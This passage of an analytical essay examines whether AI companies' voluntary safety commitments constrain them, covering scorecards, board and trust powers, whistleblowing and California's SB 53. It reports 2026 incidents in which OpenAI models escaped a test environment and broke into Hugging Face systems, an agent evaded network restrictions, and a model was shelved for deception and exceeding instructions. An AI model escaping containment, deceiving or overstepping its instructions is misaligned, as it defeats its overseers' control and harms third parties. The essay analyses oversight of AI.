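The pledge may still have constrained Google, since it lasted more than six years and a company has little reason to delete a promise that never gets in its way. Google may also have deleted it partly to please the new US administration, in which case the deletion is weaker evidence of what the pledge had prevented. But rewriting the pledge would probably have been much harder in 2018, when thousands of employees were openly protesting and AI researchers could easily find work elsewhere. By 2025 Google had cut 12,000 jobs in a single round and fired its most visible protesters. Google also stood out less for dropping the pledge by then, because its rivals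 had dropped similar promises or never made them. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to US defense agencies that November.

*r* can therefore fall even if the text doesn't change. Google's management could also amend the principles on its own, with a blog post and no notice, and it did not have to give up anything it wanted to do so. The Soviet government had neither advantage in 1975. Entrapment would work better on AI companies if changing a policy required someone else's consent, or if the promise were part of a contract that the company wanted to keep.

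### Who can afford to cite the text

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its word. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Jan Leike helped lead. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders could not check this at the time, and most learned of it only after the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

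People leaving OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep quiet. *Vox* reported that same month that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity had made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back anyone's equity. Some former staff have since cited the company's founding charter in litigation over its purpose.

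In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It explained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. A company that breaks its own voluntary safety policy may have broken no law, so an employee who reports the breach may have no legal protection. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed.

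Some recent AI laws protect employees who report certain dangers. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it told staff that they may report to regulators and promised not to retaliate. Where no such law applies, an employee who wants to quote a company's safety policy against it has to rely on assurances like these, which the company can also amend.

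## Scrutiny by outsiders with no legal powers

Journalists, researchers and campaigners can criticize a company without risking a job there. They can publish a score, a ranking or a story, but it will matter only if someone the company depends on pays attention.

### Law schools and their rankings

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. For most of that time, it combined surveys of academics and lawyers with figures such as students' test scores, graduates' employment and the school's spending. Although the magazine can't fine a dean or demand a school's files, Sauder and Espeland (2009) found in *The Discipline of Rankings* that its rankings had come to influence work throughout the schools, and that the schools had been unable to shield themselves from it.

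The schools did not decouple, although Meyer and Rowan's theory would lead one to expect it. A school could have appointed someone to fill in the magazine's questionnaire and let everyone else carry on as before. Sauder and Espeland explained the result with the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that people who expect others to watch them and compare them with a standard begin to supervise themselves. The magazine published its list every year, and applicants, alumni and employers read it. A school that stood still would drop if its rivals improved. Administrators came to consider how decisions about admissions or scholarships would affect the school's rank, without anyone from the magazine asking them to.

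On this account, decoupling depends on how strictly outsiders enforce a standard, how much insiders can hide, and whether insiders absorb the pressure. Sauder and Espeland think law school staff absorbed it because they were anxious about the rankings, because administrators who tried to manipulate the numbers got drawn in, and because staff resisted the rankings. Even resistance can have this effect, because a dean who wants to discredit a ranking has to study the formula and explain the school's position to worried alumni, which makes the ranking a bigger part of the job.

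No single school could change the formula, so *r*, the difficulty of rewriting the rule, was in effect unlimited. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard said they would stop giving the magazine data, and dozens of schools followed. The magazine kept ranking them using public figures, though it also changed the formula and gave less weight to the opinion surveys.

Much of what schools did to climb the rankings had little to do with teaching law. Some moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programs, whose students the magazine did not count at the time. Some gave their own graduates short-term jobs around the date when it counted employment. A few lied about their data. In 2012 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, fined the University of Illinois $250,000 for reporting false test scores and grades. The rankings did constrain the schools, but they enforced the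 magazine's formula, and a better rank did not prove that a school offered a better legal education.

### What companies do when outsiders can't see

Law schools had to publish figures that outsiders could compare. Many companies can hide more, but Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), found that only some do. They studied 17 multinational companies, grouped in pairs and trios from the same industry. All had adopted social responsibility policies, but some carried them out more fully than others. The researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union officials.

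To estimate how much companies in each industry could conceal, they asked the outsiders to rate companies and compared their ratings with those of a rating agency that had better data. In food and banking, the outsiders consistently rated companies too highly. The outsiders knew much more about chemical companies, whose emissions data are public.

Two food companies, which the researchers call Consumption and Edible, had equally ill-informed critics. Managers at Consumption saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. They put it under corporate relations, won awards for the company's reputation and changed little inside the company. Edible's managers saw business opportunities in their social responsibility policy and carried it out. Outsiders who can't tell good companies from bad are wary of all companies, so a company that wants outsiders as partners has a reason to let them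 see more of what it does.

Three other companies failed to follow their policies even though outsiders could see fairly well what they were doing. Managers disagreed among themselves about what social responsibility meant, as did the outsiders, and each division worked out its own answer. Crilly and colleagues call this "muddling through". Exposure might embarrass such a company, but its managers would still not know which of the conflicting demands to meet.

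The evidence is thin for such a detailed explanation. Only three companies fit each of the two routes to noncompliance. Two companies in the extractive industries matched on all four factors the researchers used to explain behavior, yet only one followed its policy consistently. If the pattern holds for AI developers, more public information would help most at companies whose executives treat safety mainly as a way to avoid trouble, because they are the most likely to exploit outsiders' ignorance.

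### Scoring the White House commitments

The promises that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward came with no monitoring system. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess whether the companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outside experts to attack its models and look for flaws. They answered these for all sixteen signatories, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

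The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3 percent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17 or 23 percent, depending on which of two conflicting scores for Palantir is right, and most companies got zero. The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34 percent. This is odd, because a company that offers rewards for such reports has good reason to advertise them.

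A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might have excellent security but good reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Points can be misleading too. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

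It is also hard to tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they had to do so to sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues examined, a high score may mean that the promise required little.

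The exercise was more useful for checking companies' claims about their own compliance. Salesforce, for instance, had cited its rewards for finding security flaws but had not specified that they covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

### Grades for AI developers

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence available by June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

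Companies seem to respond to scores, mostly by publishing more. When Stanford researchers launched their Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, developers averaged 37 points out of 100. Seven months later the average was 58, partly because developers had released information at the researchers' request. It fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had also changed the questions.

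The Future of Life Institute has had similar results. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and a year later Anthropic had published one as well. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed five leading companies' responses to the institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, was no longer one of them. A company that dislikes a scorecard can stop cooperating, apparently with few consequences.

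Publishing a policy or answering a survey requires little of a developer, but the leading developers have retreated from a promise that could require far more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. One member of the panel thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. Leading developers that all weaken the same pledge need not fall behind one another in the ranking.

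AI companies can ignore a bad grade more easily than law schools can a bad rank. Applicants use the rankings to choose a school, and a school that drops may lose its best students the following year. No comparable group seems to choose an AI developer by its safety grade. Some recruits may, but there is little evidence about how many.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Reporters can have more effect than graders if they find a breach of a specific written rule. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington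 & Burling and said its standard terms of service prohibited this type of use.

On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting the report and that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The AP had published its own findings on the military's use of Azure earlier that year, according to AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Employees had also been protesting, some of them outside executives' homes, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance*. Still, the link between the article and the decision is unusually clear, because Microsoft cited the article as its reason for the review. Smith also acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments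 to customers.

Microsoft's terms of service applied to its customers, so the company could enforce them without admitting that it had broken a promise of its own, and it gave up only part of its business with the Israeli defense ministry. It is harder for reporters to get a safety framework enforced this way, because the company that would have to act on the story is the one that broke the rule.

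Microsoft's conduct came to match its terms, but the effect on the surveillance itself was probably small, because the Israeli military unit seems to have needed only a new supplier. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* reports that *The Guardian* found the unit had quickly moved its data off Microsoft's servers after the first story, reportedly to Amazon. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up the data.

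### Visible compliance with little reduction in risk

Outsiders can reward only what a company lets them see, and a company that knows this may put its effort into what is visible. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. An auditor with access to the company could check both the claims and the spending.

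Outsiders can find out some things without the company's help. Anyone can test a model after its release. The panel gave xAI an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But outsiders need the company's help to test a model that it is using only internally. OpenAI disclosed that a model had been in broad internal use for a period before external testers finished their work.

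*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how visible compliance can coexist with little reduction in risk. An AI vendor chooses how open to be, *t*, and how much risk to remove, *e*, which lowers the chance of harm from θ to θ − *e*. Customers buy the product only if *t* reaches a fixed minimum, such as a set of documents and standard test results, and then choose how closely to monitor it, *m*. In the simplest version, the chance that usable evidence comes to light is 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*), which rises with both openness and monitoring. The vendor's expected penalty is proportional to the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of evidence.

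The vendor is only as open as it has to be, because more openness would cost money, win no more customers and make a penalty more likely. It reduces risk only while doing so saves at least as much in expected penalties as it costs. Customers could make up for weak enforcement by monitoring more, but evidence helps them only if they can credibly threaten to leave or get compensation. Leaving is expensive once they have built their systems around one vendor's model, so they monitor less. This produces less evidence and gives the vendor less reason to reduce the risk. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but removes less risk than would be best for society.

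In their worked example, the chance of harm starts at 60 percent, and society would be best off if the vendor eliminated it. With locked-in customers and no independent auditor, the vendor reduces it to 37 percent. Making it much easier for customers to switch lowers the chance to 27 percent, and adding a strong independent auditor lowers it to zero.

Weak detection is enough to cause the problem, and lock-in makes it worse. Even with switching costs set to zero, the same equations give a 21 percent chance of harm.

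The result also depends on customers caring only whether the vendor meets the minimum. If they paid more for extra openness, the vendor might go further, much as Edible had a reason to earn its partners' trust. Another assumption is that whatever satisfies customers also helps to expose harm. If so, scorecards that raise the minimum would make harm less likely. In the example, doubling the minimum cuts the chance of harm with locked-in customers from 37 to about 25 percent. In practice, a vendor might meet the higher minimum with longer documents that expose nothing, and most of that reduction would be lost.

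Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. Their model has a single vendor, no reputation that builds up over time, and no evidence from journalists or campaigners. A press report would presumably work much like their independent auditor, since a vendor can't prevent one just by being less open. But the equations multiply independent evidence by the size of the penalty, so a report reduces the risk only if someone with power over the vendor acts on it.

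## Safety boards and committees with a power to stop

Directors and committee members inside an AI company could act on a damaging report, or on their own staff's test results, without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given formal powers to people who are supposed to put safety or the public ahead of profit. In the most dramatic use of such a power so far, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats as a result.

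### Powers that nobody uses

A committee that has never refused a release may still influence managers, because they may have stopped proposing anything it would refuse. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. For example, many American companies have adopted a "poison pill", which lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires too many. Bidders almost never trigger the pill, but it still affects takeovers because they negotiate with the board to avoid it.

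A strict committee may never refuse a release, because managers won't ask for approval when they think refusal is too likely. Suppose a manager would gain *g* from a release and lose *k* if the committee publicly refused it. If the chance of refusal is *q*, asking is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qk* on average, which is positive only when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *k*). If the release is worth $20 million and the embarrassment of a refusal would cost $80 million, the manager will ask only when the chance of refusal is below 20 percent. A strict committee can therefore have the same record as one that approves everything, but managers facing the strict committee fix or drop dangerous proposals before submitting them.

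A committee's power to stop projects may be ceremonial if managers launch products it should have reviewed and tell it afterward, if nobody ever delays or redesigns a project because of it, or if its members ask no questions about a case that plainly meets their grounds for stepping in. These are better signs than a lack of refusals. Outsiders can rarely check for them, because the evidence is in minutes and drafts that companies keep private.

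A long-unused power can also work when someone uses it. In November 1975 Australia's governor-general, John Kerr, dismissed Gough Whitlam, an elected prime minister whose budget the Senate had blocked. Many Australians had thought the power obsolete. The dismissal held because the people it depended on cooperated. Whitlam was furious but left office, officials took instructions from his replacement, and voters kept the replacement in power a month later. Kerr left his post early after years of protests, and no governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since.

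### What a committee needs

To stop a release, committee members need authority over that decision. They have to hear about the release before the launch date is fixed, and they need the test results as well as a summary from the team that wants to launch. They should also be able to refuse without losing money or a job.

Whether a power to stop survives depends partly on how drastic it is. Delaying a product for a month annoys people, but few employees would resign over it, whereas removing a chief executive can split a company. Directors with only the more drastic power may have to choose between starting a crisis and doing nothing, and managers can usually expect them to do nothing.

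### OpenAI's board uses its power

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board was one of the strongest safety bodies in the industry. From 2019, the nonprofit controlled a subsidiary that took investors' money and capped their returns. The directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, most held no shares in the company, and they could replace the chief executive. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

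The board had considerable authority but much less information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors could not rely on what they heard about any particular release, which helps explain why they questioned Altman's position rather than a release.

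On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave employees and investors almost no further explanation. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

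Nobody overturned the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. In practice, the decision needed the consent of employees who could leave. OpenAI's researchers could move to a competitor nearly as a group, an option Australian civil servants did not have in 1975.

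Critics have a good case that the directors prepared badly. They had no settled successor and did not make their reasons public while there was still time to persuade the staff. Defenders can reply that a board can't supervise a chief executive it doesn't believe, whatever the consequences of removing him, and both sides may be right. The episode is an imperfect test of a safety power, because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model. Bret Taylor, who became chair afterward, said the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Still, the reversal probably weakened the board's power more than years of disuse would have, because any director who later considers removing a popular chief executive will know what happened, and so will the chief executive.

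### A narrower power, and two attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained independence when Altman left it in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can delay a release, which is far less drastic than dismissing Altman and so easier to do. In November 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee is strict or compliant.

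In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new corporate structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose offices supervise charities. When the final restructuring took effect that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company.

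The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal in exchange for conditions that strengthened the committee. The committee remains part of the foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

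Before the deal, OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee by a vote, but now it would have to explain itself to two state officials who can go to court. The agreement therefore raised *r*, the difficulty of rewriting the rule. Inspectors, staff and journalists had mostly failed to raise it.

Other parts of the restructuring weakened the nonprofit's position. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and replaced the nonprofit's claim to any profit above the cap with a stake of about 26 percent. The foundation's wealth now depends on the value of OpenAI's shares, so halting a valuable release would reduce what it has to give away. At the outset, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and critics reasonably doubt that directors will be very strict in supervising a board they also sit on. Even so, the committee is probably stronger than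 it was before the restructuring, though it relies heavily on one independent chair and on attorneys general with many other duties.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He argued that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. After a trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

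Musk's suit was decided on lateness, so it did not settle whether the founding purpose could have bound OpenAI. The suit produced testimony and internal documents that outsiders would otherwise not have seen, and while it was pending it may have made OpenAI more cautious about giving up nonprofit control. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI portrayed the case as harassment by a rival. The attorneys general negotiated more lasting restrictions than Musk won through his suit.

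### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions about two models in 2026 give a better idea of what stops a release there. Both decisions followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The first decision concerned GPT-6 Astra, which had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes being able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached this level and decided to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*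 (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback, for the company's latest models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, which restarted on August 28, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had decided by September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident.

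The written rule seems to have had some effect. The framework named a capability, staff tested for it, and the promised consequence followed. It's hard to know how much of the delay was due to the framework, since OpenAI would surely have tightened security after the break-in anyway. The company also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, but scrapped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it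 had been asked to do without checking back.

Jain did not attribute the decision to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI had said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, with stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of Astra-class models, so staff had some kind of rule to apply. But GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed a standard that OpenAI was still writing. On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

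An executive, not the Safety and Security Committee, gave the public explanation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an internal advisory group may examine these decisions and the committee oversees them. The committee might have pressed for the shelving or only heard about it. Managers may also have expected the committee to object, in which case its power influenced the decision without being used.

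Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company lost by the decision. It gave up an October launch and at least some of the value of the training. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" from that month, so the delay may have been only weeks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and another escape so soon after July would have been very damaging. But OpenAI was slowing down while its main rival, Anthropic, was not. Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

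On balance, the shelving looks like a judgment by management, which took the test results seriously. It changed a decision the company had already made, and most safety policies can't be shown to have done that. But a binding constraint also has to be hard to rewrite, and OpenAI could have lowered its unpublished standard without anyone noticing. Shelving the model may make that harder next time. If OpenAI releases a later model with similar results, journalists can ask why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and not the later one, provided the company publishes enough of the results to compare them.

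Another incident that month suggests that practice still lagged behind written procedures. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out the most serious kind of alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 20 an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The alert may not have been in the most serious category. OpenAI did then halt training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

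Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is fair even if OpenAI judged this model correctly, because the public depended on the company to run the tests, set the standard for release and accept the loss. It would depend on the company again if the next model were more profitable.

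### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to give some of that responsibility to trustees with no financial stake in the company. As the company described it in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares whose only important right is to elect directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors.

The trust was slow to use this power. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its choices a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. None of the three made a career in AI safety, but people who have run large companies are harder for a chief executive to impress, and they don't need the job.

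A more serious criticism is that stockholders can take the power away. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and described the whole arrangement as an experiment, which is a sensible reason not to make it permanent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority had to be. If a few large investors could reach it together, trustees would have to avoid angering the people they were meant to restrain.

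Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 makes those terms more important. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, so an offering can strengthen or weaken an arrangement like this one. The size of the supermajority still matters, as does whether publicly held shares count toward it. Dispersed shareholders are harder to organize against the trust than a few venture capital firms, but they are less likely to have invested because of the company's mission. Listing adds one form of enforcement, since investors can sue a company that misdescribes its governance in offering documents. But they would be suing over their own losses, and they might not lose anything if the trustees quietly gave in to management.

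The trust can influence safety decisions through the board and directly through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July leaves the ordinary decisions to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who approve the company's periodic risk reports and decide whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the reports promptly afterward.

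The trust's approval is necessary only when Anthropic's justification for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. In that case, both the board and the trust have to approve the risk report. The veto is well placed, because any developer in a race can make the same argument, and the people making it are unlikely to be neutral. But the policy lets the responsible scaling officer decide how to interpret it where judgment is needed, and that officer is one of the two executives who would otherwise approve the report without a vote. Executives could also try to avoid a vote by emphasizing their other reasons for going ahead.

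Timing also limits the veto. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release, and they cover models already on the market. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval requirement applies to the risk report. The trust could therefore vote on a model that customers have been using for weeks, when withdrawing it would be much more disruptive than delaying its release.

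The trust is better placed to get information. It gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and it can demand an outside review of a risk report. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. This removes part of the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, where the plants picked their own auditors. Staff can report suspected breaches to someone other than the responsible scaling officer, and there must be a way for a complaint about that officer to reach a director. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, so executives would have trouble giving the trustees a version that staff knew was false.

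The trust has much less control over the text of the policy. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, the first of which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Trustees can argue against a revision, or eventually replace the directors who voted for it, but they can't veto it. The trust therefore only partly fixes the main weakness of voluntary commitments elsewhere, which is that they are easy to amend.

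If the trustees' directors tried to stop a release that management badly wanted, they would face much the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023. They could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the researchers stay. But Anthropic has told its employees since 2023 that the trust exists for this purpose, and a dispute over a documented risk report would be easier to explain to them than a general loss of confidence. The trustees could improve their chances by using smaller powers first, such as demanding an outside review, so that employees get used to seeing them disagree with management before a lot of money is at stake.

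## AI safety frameworks that became legal duties

Trustees and directors can hold a company to its safety policy only while its staff and investors tolerate them. An attorney general can enforce the policy without anyone's goodwill if a law makes it illegal to break it. California passed such a law in September 2025, New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union achieves a similar result differently. These laws build on documents that companies had voluntarily promised to write.

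### The promise made in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework had to explain how the company had chosen its risk thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one, including holding the model back if no safeguard was enough. The policy database AGORA keeps a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

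The company chose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could change its approach as the science developed, as long as it announced the change and gave reasons. Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and the text offered no protection to employees who reported a broken promise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would need regulation alongside them, according to Tech Monitor.

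California's lawmakers noted in their 2025 act that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some were not reporting enough. The voluntary commitments thus gave lawmakers a template for the law, and some companies' poor compliance gave them a reason to pass it.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing,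 the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models.

With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report, and a large developer that did the same now would be breaking the law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about complying with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

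Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that the law classifies as large takes in more than that in a day. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law requires no audits, although another draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers follow their own protocols, starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

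*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. The law's text provides more clearly for that trust than for the verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

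SB 53 closes part of the gap in employee protection that *A Right to Warn* described. A company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, so California's general whistleblower law can protect any employee who reports the breach to the authorities. SB 53 also adds rights for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on what it is doing about them. If one of these employees sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

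Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for these protections and excluded contractors altogether. An employee who goes to a journalist instead of an official or a manager also still takes a risk.

### Breaking the policy and rewriting it

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide how strict the framework is. Suppose two developers have each promised not to release any model that crosses a certain threshold until outside biologists have tested it. Each has a model that crosses the threshold, and the tests would take six weeks.

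The first developer skips the tests and releases its model. It has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If its release report claims it followed the framework, the claim is probably a second violation.

The second developer edits its framework the day before the release, changing "outside biologists" to "qualified biologists", and has its own staff run some tests overnight. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Its release report will have to disclose that no outsiders took part, which may prompt some awkward questions. But both models have reached the public with no outside testing, and only the first developer has clearly broken the law. (A court might decide that a company has to follow the last version it published until it publishes another, in which case the second developer would have to post its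 edit before the release. The text of SB 53 doesn't settle this.)

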